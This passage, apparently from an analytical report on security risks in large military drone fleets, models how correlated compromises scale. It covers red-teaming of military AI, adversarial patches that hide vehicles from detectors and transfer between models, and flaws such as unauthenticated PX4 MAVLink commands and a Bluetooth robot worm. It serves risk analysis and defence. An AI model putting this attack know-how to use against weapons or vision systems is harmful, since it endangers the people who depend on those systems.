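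The office's comments on shared systems are more relevant to large fleets. It said that connections between networks "magnify risks from local vulnerabilities", and that commanders' growing use of cloud services had concentrated the risks of several missions on the same infrastructure. It also recommended cyber assessments of supply chains and of "software factories" (the facilities that build and release military software), both of which the older tests tended to miss.

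DOT&E now oversees fewer weapons. Its oversight list had 265 systems in September 2024, according to its *Executive Summary*, and 173 a year later. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and drop any work that the law did not require or that others already did, according to GAO (2026). Not every removal means less scrutiny. Some programmes were cancelled or merged, and other weapons were judged to no longer need oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The military services also run their own tests. Still, the independent office has shrunk while the Pentagon is buying more software-driven weapons and buying them faster.

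### The Army's command network

The Army's NGC2 command software is an example of how security can suffer when developers work quickly. Anduril had a prototype running in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). In an internal memo signed on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, wrote that an early version had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). The memo, which later leaked, recommended treating the system as "very high risk" (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk*).

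Anduril responded that the memo was "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir, the data company that also worked on the prototype, said the Army had found no vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform, according to Evotek's *US Army Memo*. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had since turned on security features that its software already had but the first prototype did not use. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reported that Luckey also accused the leakers of bad faith. The Army told reporters that it had mitigated the problems.

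Both accounts can be true. Developers often build a working prototype first and secure it later, and Chiulli's memo may have led to the gaps being closed. The memo does show that the Army took software without basic protections as far as a field trial, but it is not evidence that an enemy broke in or that the current version is unsafe. A gap in a network that connects many weapons could matter far more than a gap in a single weapon.

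The Army has since expanded the network to more of the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions, which have tried it in a series of exercises. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, one leader argues that moving too slowly is a bigger risk to national security than moving too fast. That could be right if the alternative is fighting with older software that also has flaws. But if the Army secures each version only after soldiers start using it, an enemy may have time to attack before the flaws are fixed.

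### Have attacks on models worked in the field?

Most of the tests described so far examined passwords, networks and ordinary software, not AI models. Researchers have fooled models many times in laboratories, but conditions on a battlefield are much less controlled. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report, concluded that attacks meant to hide objects from military AI were less dangerous than academic work implied. An attacker would need to know a lot about the model and have a practical way to get the altered object in front of its sensors. Cheaper methods would usually work better. Hiding a truck under a net, for example, requires no knowledge of the enemy's model. RAND also expected combining several kinds of sensor to make the attacks harder.

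Three years later the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme to test such attacks under more realistic conditions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* states that researchers had confirmed the risks of poisoned data, adversarial patches and stolen models mostly in simulations or carefully controlled settings. Nobody had demonstrated the attacks "in operational settings", so the danger to AI on the battlefield was "largely unknown". It would therefore be premature to assume either that an enemy can fool a fleet of drones with a painted pattern or that the drones are safe.

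SABER is meant to build a red team that specialises in AI and to try its methods on real machines. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the machines include a self-driving ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider all the sensors together, because a painted pattern that fools a colour camera might leave a truck's heat signature unchanged. DARPA also planned to vary how much the attackers are told about the target. This would show how much their success depends on inside knowledge, and so test one of RAND's main reasons for doubt.

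The programme also allows for attacks that combine several methods. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that the agency had not fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks "to cause real harm on the battlefield". For example, an enemy might break into a contractor's network, steal the recognition model and use the copy to design a pattern that defeats it. Specialists would know each of these steps, but testing them one at a time could miss how well they work together.

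AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, reported that the plan for DARPA's SABER program began with four months of preparation, followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises and repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. Public descriptions of SABER cover its aims and methods rather than its results. DARPA might well keep the results secret, since a list of successful attacks would help an enemy.

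## How does the chance of compromise change as a fleet grows?

Security testers have broken into many weapons, but their results do not include the chance that an enemy compromises a given weapon in a given year, which is the number a calculation needs most. No government publishes this rate, and possibly none knows it. All the probabilities and dollar values below are therefore illustrative. The arithmetic can still show which quantities grow with the fleet, how fast they grow, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

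### If each compromise is independent

Suppose an enemy has a chance p of compromising any particular quadcopter in a year, independently of the others. Each quadcopter then has a chance of 1 − p of getting through the year safely. For all n of them to do so, the chance is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one compromise is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.001, the chance that at least one quadcopter is compromised is 9.5% in a fleet of 100, 63% in a fleet of 1,000 and over 99.99% in a fleet of 10,000. The expected number of compromised quadcopters, pn, is 0.1, 1 and 10 for the same fleets.

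The chance of at least one compromise grows almost in proportion to fleet size while the fleet is small, then levels off near 100%. If each quadcopter has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being hacked, going from 10,000 to 60,000, the size of the Pentagon's planned second-round Drone Dominance purchase, barely changes the chance of at least one compromise, but the expected number of compromised quadcopters rises from 10 to 60. "At least one will be hacked" is therefore a weak warning about a very large fleet, because it would be true of both 10,000 quadcopters and a million.

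If compromises are independent, the number each year also stays close to its average. With 10,000 quadcopters and an average of ten compromises a year, the number would be between 5 and 15 about 92% of the time, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. An army that flies thousands of cheap drones would probably lose far more than ten to wind and flat batteries. One captured or hijacked quadcopter could still kill people, but losses on this scale would not threaten the army's ability to fight.

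The chance of at least one compromise is very sensitive to p. For 10,000 quadcopters, it is 63% if p is 0.0001 and 9.5% if p is 0.00001. Knowing p to within a factor of a hundred would be good by present standards, but it would not be enough to determine whether a compromise was unlikely or almost certain.

### If the whole fleet has the same flaw

Now suppose the only danger is one flaw in the flight software, and the enemy has the same chance p of finding it and using it against every quadcopter during the year. The number of quadcopters has no effect on that chance.

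| Quadcopters | Chance of at least one compromise, independent | Chance of at least one compromise, shared flaw | Expected number compromised, either case | Number lost if the shared flaw is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 |

The expected number of compromises is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to which one an army faces. If compromises are independent, an army with 10,000 quadcopters loses about ten every year. If the quadcopters share a flaw, the army loses all 10,000 in one year out of 1,000, on average, and none in the other 999.

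Whether the shared flaw is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of quadcopters lost. If losing 10,000 were 1,000 times as bad as losing ten, the two cases would be equally bad in the long run. People usually fear the shared flaw more because they expect harm to grow faster than the number lost. An army can replace ten quadcopters from stock, but it might lose a battle if all 10,000 stopped working at once. Scharre's aggregate damage potential is the size of that event, so it rises with the fleet even when the chance of the event does not.

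Insurers have the same difficulty. An insurance company uses premiums from all its customers to pay the few who have losses that year, which works as long as the customers don't all have losses together. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) examines policies that pay out when a cloud provider goes down. Because one massive outage could produce claims from a large share of customers at once, the paper focuses on how well diversified a whole portfolio is, both in ordinary years and in a mass event, rather than on how policies are priced. An insurer can turn away a customer who depends on the same cloud provider as all the others, but an army that has already bought 10,000 identical quadcopters has fewer options.

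### Partly correlated risks

Real fleets are somewhere between these extremes. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) separates two levels of correlation: between the computers inside one firm, and between different firms. A dishonest employee might damage many computers in one firm without affecting any other, so insider attacks have high correlation inside the firm and low correlation outside it. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, can cause damage both within a firm and across firms. A firm deciding whether to buy insurance cares most about correlation among its own computers, while an insurer setting the price cares about correlation between firms.

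An army is in the same position as the firm, because a flaw in its own fleet could disarm it. The closest thing it has to an insurer is an ally that can lend it weapons. That help is much less useful if the ally bought the same quadcopter, since the borrowed weapons could have the same flaw.

Earlier writers had mostly taken the correlation for granted on the basis of anecdotes. Böhme and Kataria tried to measure it from attacks recorded by networks of decoy computers, and obtained rough estimates. One of the methods they used, the beta-binomial model, lets p vary. Some years are bad for every weapon, perhaps because an enemy has found a good exploit, and most years are quiet. Within a given year, all the weapons face the same p and the enemy's successes are independent. A number ρ (rho) between 0 and 1 measures how strongly the weapons' fates go together. The variance, which measures how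 far the yearly number of compromises tends to stray from its average, is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Even a small correlation matters in a large fleet, because the formula multiplies ρ by n − 1. In a fleet of 10,000 quadcopters with an average p of 0.001, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the number compromised in a year is about 3 if ρ is zero and about 32 if ρ is 0.01. The average is ten a year in both cases, but the higher ρ lowers the chance of at least one compromise from over 99.99% to about 37%, and raises the average number in years with any compromises to 27. Two analysts who agree about the average risk to one quadcopter could therefore disagree widely about the chance of any compromise in the coming year, because of a correlation that neither could easily detect.

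### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades. A reactor has several copies of its important safety equipment so that one can fail without causing an accident, but the copies are of little use if they all fail for the same reason. In the beta-factor model, one of the oldest ways of handling this, a fraction β (beta) of each component's chance of failure comes from causes that make every copy fail together, and the rest comes from causes that affect one copy alone.

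Applied to the quadcopters, the enemy has a chance of βp of compromising the whole fleet in a year, and a chance of (1 − β)p of compromising each quadcopter separately. The chance of at least one compromise is

1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)^n

The table gives the results for 10,000 quadcopters with p at 0.001.

| β | Chance of losing the whole fleet in a year | Expected number of separate compromises | Chance of at least one compromise |
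|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 0.045 | 0.0045% | 9.6 | Over 99.99% |
| 0.429 | 0.043% | 5.7 | 99.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |

Doubling the fleet would double the number of separate compromises and the size of a fleet-wide loss, but would leave the chance of a fleet-wide loss unchanged. The shared part contributes more to the variance than the separate part once n exceeds roughly (1 − β)/β, which is only 21 weapons if β is 0.045. For a fleet of thousands, an analyst who ignored a β of a few per cent would estimate average losses correctly but badly underestimate losses in the worst years.

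The β values of 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software come from Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. They studied a system that shuts down a reactor automatically, with eight identical processors reading its sensors. Because they lacked operating data on software that fails together, they calculated β from a score sheet. An analyst grades eight features, such as testing, safety culture and how well people understand the system, and the grades add up to a β between 0.001 and 0.999. Identical software adds about 0.24, and giving every copy the same input can add about another 0.24.

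The processors work in four pairs, and each pair has its own sensors. Shorthill and colleagues assigned another 56.8% of the software risk to failures of a single pair, because two processors with the same code and the same readings would probably make the same mistake. That left only about 0.3% of the software risk for one processor failing alone. All of these numbers are judgements, and they don't apply directly to drones.

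For hardware, engineers have records of past failures. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 1% of the failures of motor-driven pumps to start in American nuclear plants involve two pumps failing together from one cause. But the plants had only 13 shared-cause failures of all kinds between 2017 and 2020, compared with 164 between 1997 and 2001. The drop is good for safety, but it leaves so little data that Ma and colleagues think the field may need a new estimation method. Work on digital systems is still under way. If β is hard to measure in an industry that reports its failures to a regulator, it will be much harder to measure for weapons whose owners keep failures secret.

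There is also reason to expect a higher β for attacks than for accidents. Two reactor processors with the same code but different sensors may fail at different times, because the input that triggers the error reaches only one of them. Quadcopters over different stretches of front would have similar protection against accidental errors, but an attacker can remove it by sending the same malicious input to all of them. Attackers also have more reason to look for a flaw that works on 10,000 weapons than for one that works on a single weapon.

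In the basic model, each failure affects either one weapon or all of them, whereas many real failures would fall in between. Shorthill and colleagues used a modified version in which a component can belong to several groups. Suppose that the 10,000 quadcopters are divided into ten brigades of 1,000, each with its own update server, and that each quadcopter has an annual risk of 0.001. Suppose also that 5% of that risk comes from causes common to the whole army, 25% from causes common to the quadcopter's brigade, and 70% from causes that affect it alone. The army would then lose about seven single quadcopters a year, an entire brigade's quadcopters about once in 400 years, and all 10,000 about once in 20,000 years. The expected total is still ten quadcopters a year.

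Some shared dependencies should be modeled separately from β. Ma and colleagues point out that when one digital system controls several pieces of equipment, analysts should model that dependence directly instead of treating it as a coincidence between copies. By the same logic, an analyst should give an update server its own probability of compromise and list what it can reach. This takes more work, but it directs attention to the server, which the army can protect.

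None of these formulas covers compromises that spread from one weapon to another. Suppose each compromised quadcopter passes malicious code to r others on average, through the messages they exchange in a swarm. If r is below 1, one initial compromise leads to about 1/(1 − r) compromised quadcopters in total, which is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the code can keep spreading until it runs out of quadcopters to infect. The Mydoom computer virus, for example, infected an estimated million computers in five days. The value of r depends mostly on how many others each quadcopter communicates with, so a swarm of 500 could be more dangerous in this respect than 10,000 quadcopters that fly alone.

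### Splitting the fleet into different designs

An army can reduce the number of quadcopters it loses to a single compromise by buying several designs. Suppose it divides n quadcopters equally among k designs, and the enemy has an annual chance q of compromising each design, independently of the others. Compromising a design compromises every copy of it. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − (1 − q)^k, and the army loses n/k quadcopters to each one.

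The expected number lost is qn whatever k is. For the variance, the number of designs that fall has a variance of kq(1 − q). Each costs n/k quadcopters, so the army multiplies by (n/k)² and gets

n²q(1 − q)/k

Here are the results for 10,000 quadcopters with q at 0.01.

| Designs | Chance of some loss in a year | Size of each loss | Expected number lost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
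| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 995 |
| 2 | 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 704 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1,000 | 100 | 315 |
| 100 | 63% | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Using more designs makes losses more frequent but smaller. Whether this helps depends on how much of the fleet the army can lose and still operate. Suppose a commander needs 6,000 of the 10,000 quadcopters for an operation. With one design, the chance of having too few is 1%. With two designs it is 2%, because losing either one leaves only 5,000. With ten designs, the enemy would have to compromise five in the same year, which has a chance of about one in 40 million. An army that needs most of its weapons can therefore be worse off with two designs than with one, but it is far better off with ten.

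Armies rarely divide their orders equally, and an unequal division gives less protection. In the variance formula, 1/k becomes the sum of the squares of each design's share. In the second Drone Dominance round, two of the nine winning companies got 14,000 and 8,000 of the 60,000 drones. If each company supplies one design and the other seven split the remaining 38,000 equally, the nine designs give about as much protection as 7.7 equal ones. If later rounds cut the number of companies to three, the fleet would have at most the protection of three equal designs.

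Independence is the more doubtful assumption, since drones with different names can run the same flight program. Suppose ten designs share one program, and the enemy has a 0.2% chance each year of using a flaw in it against all of them. The yearly chance of losing the whole fleet is then at least 0.2%, even if the army adds more designs that use the program. A buyer who assumed the ten designs were independent because their names differed would miss nearly all of this risk. At a 1% yearly chance of losing each design, the buyer would calculate the chance of losing all ten in one year as 0.01^10, which is effectively zero.

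Designs can have the same flaw even if they have no components in common. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, distinguishes systemic vulnerabilities, where many systems rely on one weak part, from systematic ones, where developers repeat the same mistake in many places. For example, programmers at different companies may copy the same unsafe code from a popular instruction website. Replacing a common supplier would remove a systemic vulnerability, but systematic ones would remain until the developers changed their habits.

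The calculation also holds q constant, which may overstate the benefit of diversity. An army with one testing team can examine one design thoroughly or ten designs briefly. If spreading the team over ten designs raised q from 0.01 to 0.02, the expected loss would double to 200 quadcopters a year, and the chance of some loss would be about 18%. The largest losses would still be much less likely than with one design. An army might reasonably accept a higher average loss in exchange for this protection, but it should be aware of the tradeoff.

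### When a fleet becomes worth attacking

So far, n has had no effect on the enemy's chance of success against one weapon or one design. It might have such an effect, because a larger fleet gives the enemy more reason to try. Let an attack have a fixed cost C, mostly for finding a flaw and building an exploit. Let it have a chance s of success, and let v be the value to the attacker of each weapon it compromises. The expected gain is nvs, so the attack pays once

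n > C/(vs)

If C is $5 million, v is $2,000 and s is 0.25, the threshold is 10,000 weapons. With 5,000, the attacker would spend $5 million for an expected gain of $2.5 million. With 60,000, the expected gain would be $30 million.

This is the strongest mathematical case that more weapons mean more danger for each of them. The risk would jump at the threshold if there were only one attacker, but if there were many possible attackers with different costs, it would rise gradually as the fleet became worth attacking for more of them. If p rose in proportion to n, the expected number of compromises would rise with the square of n. For example, if an army went from 10,000 quadcopters to 20,000 and p rose from 0.001 to 0.002, it would expect 40 compromises a year instead of 10.

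Criminals who attack ordinary computers seem to reason in roughly this way. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* attributed the scarcity of attacks on Apple computers to economics. Breaking into a Mac or a Windows PC took about the same effort, but criminals could buy ready-made malicious software for Windows and had to build their own tools to attack Macs. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when this would change. According to Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*, the turning point in the model was a Mac market share of about 16%, if antivirus programs on PCs detected 80% of attacks.

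A simple comparison gives nearly the same figure. If Macs make up a share m of all computers and have no defences, an attacker who targets them can reach m of all computers. If PCs make up the rest and their defences stop 80% of attacks, an attacker who targets PCs can reach 0.2(1 − m). The two are equal when m is one-sixth, or about 16.7%. If PC defences stopped 90% of attacks, Macs would become the better target at a share of only about 9%. Similarly, an army that secures its largest fleet could make a smaller, less protected fleet the next target.

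The comparison with criminals is imperfect because a criminal who finds Macs unprofitable can attack somebody else, while a country at war has to deal with the weapons its enemy has. Its government may also be willing to spend far more than any financial return would justify. The value v depends on what the attacker wants to do and when, so it is not really a market price. A disabled quadcopter could be worth much more on the first morning of an invasion than in peacetime. If v were $20,000, the threshold would fall to 1,000. For a large drone aircraft with a v of $1 million, it would be 20, far below the 500 that the US Air Force plans to have.

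Other assumptions raise the threshold. The formula assumes that a successful attack would reach every weapon in the fleet. If only 5% were switched on and reachable when the attacker struck, the fleet would need 200,000 weapons to be worth the same $5 million. Using more designs also raises the threshold, since an attacker who needed a separate $5 million exploit for each of ten designs would not break even on average until the whole fleet reached 100,000 weapons.

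Shared software lowers the threshold again. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) uses the term "market-share multiplier" for the way an exploit against a dominant component affects all its users at once. An attacker who develops an exploit for a widely used flight program could use it against several armies, or against civilian drones. The relevant n is then the number of systems running the program, which may be much larger than any one army's fleet, so a small army can face the same risk as a large one.

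### What could make each weapon safer

The defender also spreads fixed costs across the fleet. A $5 million security review costs $5,000 per weapon for a fleet of 1,000, which is more than the roughly $3,000 the Pentagon hopes to pay for a drone. For a fleet of 100,000, it costs $50 per weapon. One repair can protect every copy, just as one exploit can work against every copy. Larger fleets also fly more hours, so their operators should find and report more faults.

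If these effects halved p each time the fleet doubled, the expected number of compromises would stay the same as the fleet grew. If they reduced p by less than half, the number would rise, but more slowly than the fleet. Nobody has published the data needed to tell whether attackers' interest or defenders' experience changes p more. A claim that risk must grow faster than the fleet therefore depends on an assumption about people's behaviour.

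Faster repairs reduce the chance that the quadcopter's software has a usable flaw on a given day. Suppose someone finds four such flaws a year, at random times, and the army takes three months to fix each one. On average, one flaw is unfixed at any moment, and there is a 63% chance that at least one is unfixed on a given day. If repairs take 21 days, that chance falls to about 21%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, makes a similar argument about losses that could hit many customers at once, which is that old flaws have less time to accumulate when developers rebuild much of their technology every few months. Drones stored for a year without updates would not get this benefit.

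The army will probably never finish repairing flaws. Lohn thinks the number of vulnerabilities is finite, but that people discover them as if the supply were endless. Lohn also says defensive patching is often much slower than it needs to be. If so, p depends more on how long flaws stay open than on how many the army has already fixed.

### Years of service

Keeping weapons in service longer raises the risk much as fielding more of them does. If compromises are independent and each of n weapons has a chance p of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise over t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(nt). For a given p, this depends only on the number of weapon-years, nt. A thousand quadcopters in service for ten years therefore have the same chance of at least one compromise as 10,000 in service for one year. That chance is over 99.99% if p is 0.001.

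For a flaw that the whole fleet shares, the chance that an enemy compromises the fleet at some point in t years is 1 − (1 − q)^t, where q is the chance in any one year. This doesn't depend on the number of weapons, but it rises the longer the design stays in service. If q is 0.01, the chance is 1% over one year, 9.6% over ten and 26% over thirty. Warships and aircraft often stay in service for decades, so a small fleet of them could have a higher lifetime chance of a mass compromise than a huge fleet of drones that the army replaces after two years with drones running different software.

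For weapons that explode on their first mission, the right n depends on the type of attack. The army in the earlier example receives 60,000 quadcopters a year but has only about 10,000 at a time. If the danger comes from attacks on stored or networked quadcopters, n is about 10,000 and p is the annual chance of compromise. Multiplying that p by 60,000 would overstate the danger sixfold. If the danger comes from enemy transmitters during flight, each mission is a separate exposure, so n is 60,000 and p is the chance per mission.

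Scharre argues that failures in complex systems are inevitable over a long enough period, even if they are unlikely at any given moment. That follows if the annual chance stays above some fixed minimum, but not if it falls quickly. If q started at 0.01 and halved every year as engineers removed flaws, the chance of a fleet-wide compromise over a century would be about 2%. Such steady improvement would be unusual for software that keeps changing, because each major update can add new flaws while it removes old ones. An enemy also has more years to study a design that stays in service.

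## When does one flaw open many weapons at once?

An attacker can reach a whole fleet in several ways. Every weapon may have the same bug, one server or key may command them all, or malicious code may spread from each weapon to its neighbours. The weapons may also share an AI model that makes the same mistake in all of them. Attackers have already used a central server to disable tens of thousands of civilian modems in one morning. For the other routes, the public evidence is limited to experiments and flaws that attackers could have exploited.

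### The same flaw in every copy

On 31 March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a warning about the open-source flight program PX4. By default, PX4 does not check who sent the MAVLink messages it receives. According to CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an attacker with access to the link that carries these messages could run commands on the drone without a key. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

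The cause was a default setting. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* explains that the developers leave messages unauthenticated on purpose, for development and testing. Companies that sell drones with PX4 are supposed to use an encrypted radio or switch on message signing, which makes the drone reject commands from anyone without a secret key. If a company does neither, a stranger within range can do anything the operator can, including change the mission or crash the drone.

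Nobody has published a count of the drones that still have the default setting. CISA lists the defence industry among the sectors that use PX4, but this does not show that any particular weapon is exposed. Fixing this takes longer than fixing an ordinary bug, because PX4's developers cannot repair every drone with one update. The maker or owner has to install a key on each drone. PX4 also has no automatic way to change keys, so an army that lost a key to the enemy would have to replace it on every quadcopter that used it.

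CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw when it published the warning, and OffSeq's tracking page, *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), still listed no evidence of any on 30 October. This is more reassuring about criminals than about armies, since an army that could take over enemy drones would want to keep that secret. Although the case doesn't show that anyone has hijacked a weapon, it does show that one default setting can leave many companies' products vulnerable in the same way.

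As with any shared flaw, the attacker would also have to reach each drone, usually by getting within radio range.

### One server that commands every device

A central server removes that obstacle, because the devices are already connected to it. The clearest example is the attack on the American satellite company Viasat on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attacker entered through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect to a private network from outside. The attacker then moved through the network that managed customers' modems and sent commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to get online.

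Large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within about 45 minutes. The attack cut off tens of thousands in all, including most of those active in Ukraine.

The modems obeyed the attacker because the commands were legitimate and came from the network that normally sent them, so the attacker did not need a bug in the modems. Viasat found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the modems' software or the update system. Signed updates would therefore not have prevented this attack, though they would protect the quadcopters from a false update. An army that signs its updates but lets a server send unsigned commands to "return to base" or "erase mission" would have the same weakness.

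The attack affected only one section of the network, which served households and other ordinary customers. Viasat's government customers on the same satellite kept their service. The company largely stabilised the network within hours, but repairing the modems took much longer. Some received a fix over the air. For others, a new modem was the quickest solution, and by 30 March Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors. The attack did no permanent damage to the hardware, because a factory reset could restore the old modems.

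The attack probably had a military purpose, although the modems were neither weapons nor AI systems. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a NATO-accredited research centre's legal database, cites press reports in which US officials blamed the Russian military and a Ukrainian official described a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war.

A server can also expose a fleet without anyone breaking into the server. In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer a DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller. With help from an AI coding assistant, he extracted the digital token proving that he owned that one robot. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras and switch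 on their microphones, but he reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

DroneXL (2026) traced the problem to a server that passes messages between the robots and DJI. The server checked that a user had logged in but not which robots belonged to that user. DJI's home batteries used the same server and appeared in the list too, so one flaw exposed two products that otherwise had little in common. DJI fixed the main fault with two automatic patches on 8 and 10 February, though at least one other flaw was still open on 17 February.

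DJI could repair the fault quickly because the robots' owners did not have to do anything. The Viasat attack, however, disconnected customers' modems from the network that would normally have delivered a repair. A competent attacker who controlled a weapons server would presumably try to cut the weapons off from repairs in the same way.

### The attack on Russian drone software

The closest public case to a hacked weapons fleet is a July 2025 attack on Russian Hackers for the Front. This volunteer group makes "1001", a modified version of the software on DJI's consumer drones. It removes DJI's limits on height and distance, hides the drone from some detectors and helps it cope with false satellite signals. Service centres install it from special laptops that receive new versions from the group's servers. The attackers got into the servers, put a false message on the laptops and shut the servers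 down, according to Shakirov in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*.

The group had more than 400 service centres by August 2024, and by the end of May 2025 it claimed to have converted 250,000 drones. But the attackers could not have reached all of those drones through the servers. A drone gets the software only when someone brings it to a service centre, so a malicious version would have spread only as fast as the centres worked, which Shakirov puts at about 500 to 560 drones a day. If it had gone unnoticed for a week, it would have reached at most about 3,900 newly converted drones, plus any older ones brought in for an update.

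That does not seem to have happened. The group checked its software and reported that nobody had altered it in the week before the attack. It still told the centres to switch off their laptops as a precaution, as The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* also reports. The main effect was therefore a pause in converting drones. Shakirov thought the pause could matter if it lasted, although Russia had other ways to convert drones. Later that month, The Record described the interruption as brief.

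Almost all of these details come from the group itself, which had reasons to exaggerate its importance and play down the damage. The analyst Sam Bendett has questioned one of its earlier totals. Nobody claimed responsibility for the attack, but in February 2024 Ukrainian military intelligence and the volunteer IT Army of Ukraine had both taken credit for a similar disruption of COS Project, which makes software for drone controllers.

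Both targets were military, but the attackers did not take command of drones in the air in either case. They interrupted the supply of software to drones that people mostly flew by hand. The attacks are good evidence that countries at war look for the servers behind a drone fleet, but weaker evidence about what would happen if attackers took command of the drones.

### Infection from one robot to the next

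An attacker without a server to use might get the weapons to infect one another. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots use Bluetooth when an owner first connects them to Wi-Fi, and all the affected models had the same secret keys built into their software. Anyone nearby who had the keys could take complete control of a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that an infected robot could look for others within Bluetooth range and infect them automatically.

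The flaw affected two four-legged robot models and two humanoid models. A buyer with one of each would have had four designs that shared the same weakness. Separate keys for each robot would have stopped an infection from spreading this way.

Nobody has reported such an outbreak. The demonstration that Makris and Finisterre published only makes a robot restart, and they infer from how the flaw works that an infection could spread between robots. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how far an infection would spread. Because Bluetooth has a short range, an infected robot might reach dozens of others in a warehouse full of robots that are switched on, but none if it patrols alone. Quadcopters would face the same limit, and are probably most exposed to infection when they charge or update side by side, or fly in a swarm.

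The researchers contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after the researchers had gone public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris pointed out that malicious code can stop a robot from installing new software, so even a prompt fix may fail against this type of infection. Someone would then have to repair each infected robot by hand.

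These were commercial robots, not weapons, although police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing one. The case shows that a company can sell robots that are already vulnerable to infection.

### An AI model that makes the same mistake everywhere

Suppose a painted pattern hides a truck from one quadcopter's recognition model. Every other quadcopter in the fleet has an identical copy of the model, so the pattern will probably hide the truck from them too if they approach from a similar angle. Sending ten more gives the army ten more pictures of the truck, but no independent check on what they show. The attacker doesn't have to connect to any of the quadcopters, but would have to paint every vehicle it wanted to hide.

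Giving half of an army's quadcopters a different model helps less than one might expect, because a pattern made to fool one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers an explanation. A model that learns to recognise trucks will use anything in the pictures that reliably goes with the label "truck". This includes features that people also use, such as wheels, and faint regularities that people do not notice and that a small change can destroy. The paper argues that these brittle features are really present in the data, so models that different teams train on different samples tend to learn similar ones. A pattern that disrupts those features can then fool all of the models.

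Other researchers attribute transfer to similar weights (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) or to similar boundaries between categories, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024). The explanations are compatible, since models that learn the same features would probably have similar boundaries.

If these explanations are right, a pattern should transfer best between models that use the same features in similar ways. Replacing the model on half the quadcopters with a newer version from the same family might therefore give little protection, while a different type of model could give more. Transfer may also depend on the pattern's level of detail. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents clothing patterns designed to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above a road, a view a little like a drone's. It cites earlier work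 in which smooth patterns transferred better than finely detailed ones, because fine detail tends to rely on the quirks of a single model.

An attacker can also make transfer more likely by designing a pattern against several models together. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches made using two detectors. They also worked substantially on other detectors, and they still worked after printing. Patches made without any detector in mind do much less. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches designed for models that only label whole pictures reduced one detector's precision score from 36.7 to 33.4. When the researchers also added noise to the pictures, the score fell to 15.9. Some of that further drop presumably came from the noise alone, but dust, vibration and bad light make battlefield pictures noisy too.

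All these results come from researchers' tests, mostly on pedestrians and road traffic. No public case shows a pattern defeating a fleet of weapons, and RAND's doubts about whether such attacks are practical in war also apply here.

### Poisoning a model before anyone copies it

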